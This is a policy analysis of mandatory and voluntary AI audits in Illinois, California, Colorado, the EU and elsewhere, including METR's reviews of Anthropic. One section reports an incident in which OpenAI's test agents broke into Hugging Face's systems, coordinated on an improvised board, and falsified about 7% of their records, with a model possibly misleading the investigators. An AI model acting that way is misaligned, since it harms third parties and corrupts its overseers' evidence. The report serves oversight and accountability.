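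The law covers *catastrophic risk*, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover biased hiring or most other everyday harms.

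The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the measures the developer will take at those thresholds, the protection of unreleased models from theft, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must also implement the framework and comply with it.

From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, it must retain an auditor each year. The auditor's report has to include:

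- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

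Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. These rules are looser than the EU's for online platforms. Illinois doesn't limit how many years a firm may audit the same company, and it doesn't explicitly ban auditors that recently sold the company other services. The state doesn't approve auditors either, but they need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

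The law is more generous on access. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to view this material on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The Illinois act requires an audit only of the developer's compliance with "this Section", the one on frameworks and published reports. Summaries of the law tend to miss this limit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), for example, describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations. The duties to report incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would see whether the company has a procedure for handling incidents, since the framework must cover that, but the act doesn't require the auditor to certify that the company reported them to the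 state.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. If the two offices ask for the report, they too get it "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to hold some. But the act gives the state no clear right to demand one, so the officials who can punish a developer may know less than the auditor it hired.

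The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations listed in the bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly include skipping the audit, making false statements about catastrophic risk and failing to follow one's own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. The caps are the same for all covered developers, so the maximum first fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and 0.002% for one with $50 billion in revenue. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms in the EU risk fines of up to 6%.

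An unfavourable report has no automatic effect. The developer can keep its model on the market and doesn't have to accept the auditor's recommendations, though the attorney general could use the findings in a lawsuit.

### A weak framework, faithfully followed

A developer could promise very little in its framework. Before each release, two employees would spend two days asking the new model for help with making a dangerous virus. The company would treat the model as dangerous only if it wrote complete and correct instructions unaided, and would then add a filter. The framework would cover all ten subjects, some in a single sentence.

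The model never writes the full instructions, but it answers most of the intermediate questions well enough to help a determined amateur. The auditor asks for the records and finds that two employees ran the test over two days, the result fell below the threshold, and the company published a fair summary. The auditor should report that the developer has substantially complied, because the company did what it had promised, even though the test was poor and the threshold was far too high.

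A careful developer might promise four weeks of testing by outside biologists but stop after three to meet a launch date. The auditor would have to report the shortfall if it is a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek a fine. The developer would then have a worse audit than a less careful competitor, despite having tested its model much more thoroughly.

This gives developers a reason to promise less. The competitor could also have avoided the problem by changing its framework from four weeks to three before the launch, because the law allows 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. The shorter test would then have complied, though the public record of the change might have been embarrassing.

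The law puts some pressure on developers with weak frameworks. A developer has to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's best practices, so testing a model with only two days of questioning would look odd next to what its rivals do. It can tell the public that its tests rule out help with weapons only if it does so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Anyone can read the framework and criticize it, but if critics persuade nobody, the developer can keep its low standards, and each year's audit will confirm that it has met them.

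There is a case for auditing compliance before safety, because experts don't agree on how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. Auditors under the Digital Services Act have already declined to vouch for recommender systems, which are much better understood than the most capable AI models. An auditor with a legal duty to certify that a model was safe might reasonably refuse the job. A compliance audit can at least catch a company that announces strict tests and then skips them. But customers and politicians may take a finding that a company "substantially complied" to mean that its model is safe.

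### Verification bodies, federal bills and the EU code

Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers or their models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers who obtained it would have gained a defence against certain lawsuits by people their AI had injured. The bill's later term for these bodies was "independent verification organisations".

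Unlike the Illinois auditor, a certifying body of this kind could set demanding safety standards and refuse to certify careless developers. But if several certifiers compete for customers, a developer could choose the most lenient, and anyone injured as a result would bear the loss. How well this worked would depend on how strictly the state supervised the certifiers.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that some bills in Congress would also bring in outside checks. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy rather than to a private auditor. The VET AI Act of 2024 would have had a federal standards agency write voluntary guidelines for outside assessors.

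Illinois has prepared for a federal law. A developer may satisfy SB 315 by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, but according to the Illinois General Assembly's text those rules must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A federal law that required only disclosure wouldn't qualify. (Congress could still override the state law altogether.)

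The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it does not require outside evaluators. Providers can sign the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show compliance. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for severe risks, in addition to running their own tests.

These evaluators examine the model, so they could discover that the careless developer's model helps people make viruses, a risk the Illinois auditor might never test for. However, they don't judge whether the company follows its framework as a whole. A developer subject to both regimes could have its model tested in Europe and its conduct audited in Illinois, possibly by people who never see each other's evidence.

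The code lets a provider skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process. The second is when it can't find a qualified evaluator despite looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it leaves a provider better off if its search fails, so somebody should check how hard it looked.

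### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside review already happens voluntarily, and much of the published work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

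METR has also reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research and development.

On October 20, METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's reporting, which covered *misalignment*, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't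 confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The three reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only small changes after its comments. Their review is credible criticism, but an Illinois auditor could not work this way, because reading a company's own account doesn't establish whether it is true.

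METR then got much more access. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. On November 5, METR published two documents based on extensive private data. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

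An Illinois auditor might have to decide whether a developer has crossed a threshold in its own framework. If the framework requires extra precautions above that threshold, a developer that wrongly believes it is below it may be breaking its own rules. The auditor would need enough technical skill to disagree with the company's scientists about what their measurements mean.

In the second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), deeper access for the reviewer meant that the public saw less of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and had the right to disclose that important evidence was missing, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. This November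 assessment was much better informed than the October review, which readers could see in full but which was based on little evidence.

METR's independence is also disputed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every frontier developer should admit embedded evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) answers in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that the company can take away any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

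The point about authority is stronger than the one about social ties. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't expel its supervisor for writing a harsh report. The social ties matter too, but they haven't stopped METR from publishing conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic. METR may have less of a financial conflict of interest than a commercial auditor would under SB 315, because its standard policy is to take no payment for independent assessments of this kind.

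### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned of the breach a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI then invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved.

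Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt agreed with OpenAI in advance on seven questions for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). These included which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and whether they worked together. Six resembled questions that METR had previously proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

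The researchers didn't check OpenAI's own investigation. Their scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned repairs would be enough. These questions are the most relevant to whether such a breach could happen again. An auditor under SB 315 would have to examine some of them, because a framework must cover the internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

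The researchers planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but the company invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in total. They received about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised and roughly 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They had no direct access to the company's infrastructure and couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.

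OpenAI chose the first 285 or so records by searching for signs of the intrusion. Investigators who see only the records a company selects can't know what it left out. The researchers dealt with this fairly well. They got a broader set of records from OpenAI for the final round, and they traced a random sample of 100 messages from the board back to the agents that wrote them. From this they estimated that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

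Two other problems were harder to solve. The researchers found that the agents under examination had falsified parts of about 7% of the records, although the cases they saw were small and obvious. Financial auditors face a similar risk from dishonest managers who alter the books. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They reported that they had found errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They thought an inquiry on this scale would have been impossible in the time available without it.

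OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms of the inquiry. The researchers say they disclosed every redaction important to their conclusions, and they mark one place where OpenAI removed details of how it had trained the main model. They weren't allowed to verify OpenAI's own report and hadn't seen it before publication. OpenAI also hired advisers, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names the security company CrowdStrike as one that validated key findings.

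Within a few weeks, while the company was still working out what had happened, the inquiry gave the public a detailed account it would not otherwise have had. No law required OpenAI to allow the inquiry. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 didn't even require the breach to be reported, because it defines a critical safety incident narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. Illinois uses a similar definition, so its 72-hour reporting rule might not cover a comparable breach either.

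### Proposals for stronger audits, and the objections

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Anthropic, the companies will work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes it as telling the companies to police themselves. The ethics guidelines of 2019 also relied on self-policing, but the accord is much narrower in subject and its signatories have promised to accept outside scrutiny.

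Brundage and colleagues, whose definition of a frontier audit goes well beyond testing a model, propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, much as the three researchers did at OpenAI. At the highest, which nobody can yet deliver, they would check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tried to deceive them. Such a scale would let readers tell a brief visit from a thorough investigation, which the word "audit" alone doesn't.

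Companies' first objection is that auditors could expose their trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues accept that the risk is real. Even someone who can only send a model questions may be able to work out some of its design, extract training data or use the answers to train a competing model, and an embedded evaluator sees far more. Illinois lets developers keep the material on their own premises and limit copying. This protects the secrets but weakens the audit somewhat, since the inquiry at OpenAI would have been nearly impossible if the researchers couldn't have copied messages into their own analysis.

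Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditors could make up for limited access with more data and computing power, and found that it depends on what the auditors are looking for. They describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and a larger group of auditors with less access but more independence. SB 315 is meant to combine access and independence by giving wide access to a firm that has no financial interest in the developer.

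Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the companies that SB 315 covers. In six days, the researchers at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing, which the company supplied free. A full audit, including salaries, might cost ten times as much, but that would still be less than 1% of revenue for the smallest company that needs one. Cost would be a more serious objection if a future law extended audits to small developers.

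The shortage of auditors is harder to fix. Accounting firms know how to test internal controls but not how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, and many of the people with that skill are current or former employees of the developers. SB 315 lets an audit firm hire such experts as contractors and disclose their conflicts of interest, which may be the only practical arrangement for the first few years. But if each developer needs a team like METR's every year, METR can't supply them all.

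SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Goyal and colleagues cite the lack of clear standards for an effective AI audit as a known problem, and the act does not assign any state agency to write them. Unless someone writes them before 2028, each auditor will have to decide how many test records to inspect and how large a deviation must be to count as material. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers try a voluntary audit before the law requires one, which would help them find faults early and give auditors some practice.

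## Which other governments require audits or assessments, and which withdrew them?

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in 2024 and repealed it in May 2026, before any company had to comply. In September 2026, California passed a law requiring independent audits of companion chatbots that children can use. Canada, South Korea and the United Kingdom rely mostly on self-assessment or voluntary checks. China also lets companies do much of the checking themselves, but its regulators can order a company to hire an outside auditor.

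### Colorado's 2024 act and its repeal

The Colorado AI Act covered software that was a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, medical care and a few other important matters. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new rules, companies using such software had to take reasonable care, which they could demonstrate by running a risk management programme based on a federal framework. They also had to assess each system's impact every year.

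Colorado's law would have required a self-assessment rather than an independent audit. A Denver supermarket that used the interview tool could have written its own impact assessment, and the public would not have seen it. The repeal was therefore a smaller loss than news of it might suggest.

Colorado's AI act was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators failed to amend it in the regular 2025 session, then used a special session to postpone it to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop it. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, reports that xAI argued that parts of the act violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that the US Justice Department asked to join the case. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement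 on April 27.

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. The lawsuit didn't start the rewrite, though it may have added urgency. Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026) reports testimony that the governor's working group had already spent six months on the rewrite.

| | 2024 act | SB 26-189, from January 2027 |
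|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No, but ordinary discrimination law applies |
| Risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Notice that software is involved | Yes | Yes, with less detail |
| Explanation after a bad outcome | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Chance to challenge the decision | Yes | Yes, by human review where "commercially reasonable" |
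| Independent audit | No | No |

Under the new law, a rejected applicant in Denver must receive a plain description of the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can then ask for the tool's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lets the applicant have factual errors corrected, but not scores or predictions. The human reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision and must look at the underlying evidence, not simply defer to the software.

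Colorado's new law also covers more hiring software than New York's, because it applies to any output that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. For example, it covers an interview score that counts no more than a phone call or references, which New York's law does not. An applicant in Denver would therefore learn about a tool that an employer in New York would not have to disclose, though nobody would have to test it in either city.

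#### Whether the new law still protects people

Supporters describe the replacement as a better-aimed law rather than a retreat. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both versions, called the first "pretty aggressive" and said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Goodwin argues that companies may end up testing their software anyway. When an applicant sues for discrimination, the new law divides fault between the software's developer and its user, and it voids contract terms that would shift liability between them. Both therefore have a reason to collect evidence that they took care.

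That is plausible for a vendor with hundreds of customers and a legal department, but a small employer that expects no lawsuits has much less reason to pay for tests. A test that finds a problem could also help a future plaintiff, and companies in New York seem to have similar worries about publishing their audits. The public won't see the test results even where Goodwin is right.

EPIC, which campaigned for stronger rules, objects to the loss of the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, and says many of the industries likely to use such software are exempt. Goodwin says the law now reaches further into finance and healthcare. Both are partly right. The new law drops the old exemption for banks, although lenders can often comply by sending notices that federal law already requires. Hospitals and other bodies covered by federal health privacy law are exempt from most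 of the new law except when they hire, and insurers covered by a separate Colorado law on their algorithms count as compliant.

At the signing, James Coleman, the president of the state senate, said he had applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing, then applied again two weeks later as James and got it. Under the new law, he might have learned that software had helped to reject the first application, and what role it had played. He probably wouldn't have learned that applicants called Rashad did worse than applicants called James, because that only shows when somebody compares many applicants. An impact assessment, unlike an individual explanation, could have included such a comparison.

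Enforcement will also be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies normally get 60 days to correct a violation before he can sue. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work would take 40% of one full-time employee's time. He must also write rules on the rights to an explanation and human review by January 1, 2027, which could make both rights stronger or weaker than they look in the statute.

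### California's privacy regulations

The California Privacy Protection Agency finished rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits in September 2025. They apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, these are businesses that have revenue above roughly $28 million, hold data on at least 100,000 people or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

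The rules on automated decisions start on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law. A business must tell people beforehand how the technology works and what part it plays, and must explain a decision on request. It must also let people opt out, though DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead. None of these duties requires the business to test the software.

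California's rules cover only technology that substantially replaces human judgement. They do not apply if a supermarket manager understands the interview score, considers it along with other information and has the authority to ignore it. An employer can therefore avoid the rules fairly easily by adding a manager who really does review the applications. Hiring tools that only assess whether someone can do the job are also exempt from the opt-out and appeal requirements. The tool must work for that purpose and not discriminate unlawfully, so an employer relying on the exemption would be wise to test it.

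Since January 2026, California has required businesses to write their own risk assessments for uses of personal data that pose a significant risk to privacy. By April 2028, they must send the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) a summary and a statement that they have completed the assessments, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

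The largest businesses, with revenue above $100 million, must certify their first cybersecurity audit by April 1, 2028, and smaller ones follow in 2029 and 2030. The auditor can be an employee, but Faegre Drinker's *Cybersecurity Audits Under the California Consumer Privacy Act* explains that an internal auditor must report to a manager who isn't directly responsible for cybersecurity. *The California Privacy Protection Agency Advances Regulations to Reign in AI* (2025) points out that the agency receives a certificate that the audit took place, not the report itself. The audit covers matters such as software configuration, network monitoring and staff training, so a company could pass even if its hiring tool rejected every applicant over 50.

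### Adam's Law

Adam's Law (SB 1119) requires an independent audit. It covers companion chatbots, which can keep up a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. The bill passed the state senate 39 to 0 and the assembly 64 to 4, and California Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025. *A Victory for Children*, a statement by the bill's authors from Sen. Steve Padilla's office, says that ChatGPT had coached him.

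Most of the duties start in July 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, its operator must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. If children can use it, the operator must also switch off push notifications by default, limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings, and have a plan for users who talk about suicide. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest in a child or using excessive flattery.

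The operator must have its first audit by January 1, 2029, or before release for a chatbot that comes out later, and another every two years after that. According to the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an independent third-party auditor must report whether the operator has followed policies that meet each requirement, how it tested its safeguards, and where it has materially departed from the law. An earlier version of the bill called for annual audits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

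An auditor can easily check some of these requirements, such as whether a test account registered to a 14-year-old loses access after an hour. Flattery is harder to check because the law defines it as praise that is "disproportionate to the context", and two auditors could reasonably disagree about the same conversation. Even so, the auditor can work from the legislature's list, whereas an AI developer's auditor in Illinois will rely largely on standards the developer has chosen.

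Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could bring penalties of up to $50 million. The attorney general can also ask a court to order changes, and families can sue over certain violations that cause actual harm. A material departure from the law's requirements is unlawful no matter who finds it, but an unfavourable audit doesn't automatically trigger penalties, court orders or lawsuits.

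The operator must publicly post a high-level summary of the audit report within 90 days and send the attorney general a fuller summary within 30 business days. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause and with redactions, and must keep it confidential.

Two exemptions limit the audit's reach. Until 2032, it applies only to operators with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, so a small company that makes only companion chatbots could avoid it, although the other duties would still apply. Operators that bar children altogether are also exempt, but they must publish how they check users' ages. The rule for major updates is also weak, because an operator needs an extra audit only if its own risk assessment shows that the update increases the danger to children, and an operator in a hurry has a reason to conclude that it doesn't.

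#### Who may carry out the audit

California also passed a law regulating AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law must register with the state. The law, as published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars registered auditors from checking their own work or having a financial interest that would impair their judgement. They must report any important gaps in the evidence they received. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the register, whereas New York City keeps no list of auditors.

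Legislators softened the bill before passing it. An earlier version would have banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bans them from seeking such a job only during the audit. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's independence standards.

Together, the two laws may leave a gap in the rules on auditor independence. Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, and the shorter one applies if AB 1405 has taken effect by January 1, 2027, as it should. The shorter version omits the ban on financial ties between auditor and operator and the requirement that the lead auditor sign under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 has its own rules on independence, but they apply only to registered auditors, and the state doesn't have to open the register until the day the first audits are due. An auditor who finished an audit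 in 2028 might therefore be subject to neither set of detailed rules. The auditor would still have to be an independent third party, but the law would do little to define independence. The state could probably fix this by opening the register early.

Newsom signed a third bill, SB 813, at the same time as AB 1405, according to CIO Dive. Its scheme for independent verification organisations is still voluntary, but the state's Government Operations Agency, instead of the attorney general, will direct it, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

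### Canada, China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

Canada's main AI assessment applies to its own government. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, a federal department that uses software to make or support decisions about people must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it starts using the system, and publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels.

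From the second level up, the department must also have at least one expert review the system, or two at the highest level, and publish the review or a summary. The expert can be an academic or a contractor but can also work elsewhere in government, so the review isn't always independent. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive is fairly transparent, since anyone can read the completed questionnaires, but the department fills in the answers itself.

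Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have let a minister order a private company to carry out an audit or hire an independent auditor if the minister had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, so its duties on companies never became law.

China has two systems. One, in force since March 2022, requires a company whose recommendation algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filing, part of which is public, includes a self-assessment of the algorithm. These filings give the regulator a list of important algorithms but do not involve an independent examiner.

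The second system comes closer to an audit. Since May 2025, a company that handles the personal data of more than 10 million people has had to audit its compliance with data protection law at least every two years. The audit covers automated decisions, including whether they treat people unfairly. The company's own staff can do it, but the regulator can order the company to hire an outside firm after a serious data leak or if it sees a high risk to people's rights. The company must then send the regulator the report and correct the faults. No firm may audit the same company more than three times in a row.

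An ordered audit is therefore quite strict, and a company can't avoid it by keeping the results private. But the regulator decides when to order one, and the auditor examines how personal data is handled. The audit might not have to cover whether an AI system gives dangerous medical advice.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, hiring, lending and energy. Companies must manage risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and be able to explain results as far as is technically feasible. But they only have to make an effort to assess the effects on people's rights and to have high-impact systems verified or certified. The act directs public bodies to favour products that have gone through these steps. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government said it would hold off on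 fines for at least the first year.

The United Kingdom chose voluntary checks as its general policy. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, without giving the principles legal force. In September 2025 it published a plan to build up a market for AI assurance, the British term for audits and similar checks. The government proposed a voluntary code of ethics for people who do this work and, later, professional certification.

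British regulators still have some compulsory powers. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can order an organisation to submit to an audit of how it handles personal data, whether or not it uses AI. As in China, the regulator chooses which cases to pursue. The commissioner's staff carry out the audits, which avoids the problem of a company paying its own auditor but limits how many companies they can examine.

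### How the rules compare

The table compares these rules on the five features of a mandatory audit regime. "Binding check" means somebody must examine the system or the company, so a rule that only requires notices doesn't count.

| Rule | Binding check | Independent examiner | Stated criteria | Report to the public or a regulator | Consequence for failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
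| Colorado's SB 26-189 | No | No | No | No | No |
| California: automated decisions | No | No | No | No | No |
| California: risk assessments | Yes | No | Partly | Partly: a summary | No |
| California: cybersecurity audits | Yes | Optional | Yes | Partly: a certificate | Partly: a plan to fix faults |
| California: Adam's Law | Yes, from 2029 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in summary | Yes: fines and court orders |
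| Canada's directive | Yes, for federal departments | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| China: algorithm filing | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| China: routine data audits | Yes | Optional | Yes | No | Partly |
| China: ordered data audits | Yes, when ordered | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the regulator | Yes: the company must correct faults |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No: encouraged only | Optional | Partly | No | No |
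| UK assurance policy | No | Optional | No | No | No |

Of the twelve, only Adam's Law and China's ordered data audits have all five features. Only Adam's Law requires audits on a regular schedule and deals specifically with AI, and its first audits aren't due until 2029.

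## How did voluntary texts become legal duties?

Voluntary AI texts became legal duties in four main ways. EU legislators rewrote ethical principles as requirements for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission brought two industry codes under the Digital Services Act, and auditors now check whether platforms keep the promises in them. California, New York and Illinois turned a promise that AI developers had made to governments into law, with penalties. Colorado passed a law that measured companies against a voluntary federal standard, then repealed the law before it took effect.

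These changes account for much of what companies now have to do, but the methods auditors use to check compliance come mostly from employment law, accounting and product safety law.

### Principles rewritten as requirements

The EU's AI Act is the best-documented case. The European Commission had no plans for new legislation when it appointed its expert group in 2018, according to Smuha (2025) in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. The group published its ethics guidelines in April 2019, and the Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) supported the guidelines' seven requirements the same month. A white paper followed in February 2020 and a draft act in April 2021. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) describe the same sequence in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*.

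The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft describes the requirements for high-risk systems as "derived from the Ethics Guidelines of the HLEG" (the expert group) and adds that more than 350 organisations had tried them out. The Commission had also considered a voluntary label for AI systems, but chose binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

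Providing a way to stop a system went from a voluntary check to a legal requirement. The expert group's checklist asked developers whether they had provided a stop button or some other way to abort an operation safely. Under Article 14 of the Act, which Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, the people overseeing a system must be able, where appropriate, to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". A vendor of CV-ranking software could answer no to the checklist question in 2020 and carry on, but selling software without a way to stop it could be unlawful once the duties begin in December 2027.

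The Act has no official table matching the guidelines to its articles, and some of the seven requirements correspond to more than one. This is a reasonable reading:

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Main counterpart in Articles 9 to 15 | What those articles leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people can understand, override and stop the system | Most of "agency", such as protecting people's freedom to make their own choices |
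| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15: accuracy, resilience and cybersecurity; Article 9: risk management | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality and management of data | Privacy |
| Transparency | Article 13: instructions for the organisation using the system; Article 12: automatic logs | Explanations for the people affected |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: looking for bias in data and reducing it | A general ban on discrimination; involving affected people in the design |
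| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Nearly all of it |
| Accountability | Article 11: technical documentation; Article 12: automatic logs | Redress for people the system harms |

*AIA in-depth #3b*, an analysis of the Act's 2021 draft by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, lists human autonomy, privacy, explainability, non-discrimination, and environmental and societal well-being as missing elements. Some of these omissions matter less than they seem to, because EU law already protected privacy and banned many kinds of discrimination, and the Act leaves those laws in force. Legislators also partly addressed explainability before the Act passed by adding Article 86, which lets people ask for an explanation of many decisions that rely on high-risk systems. The organisation using the system must provide the explanation, and this duty is not part of the provider's conformity assessment.

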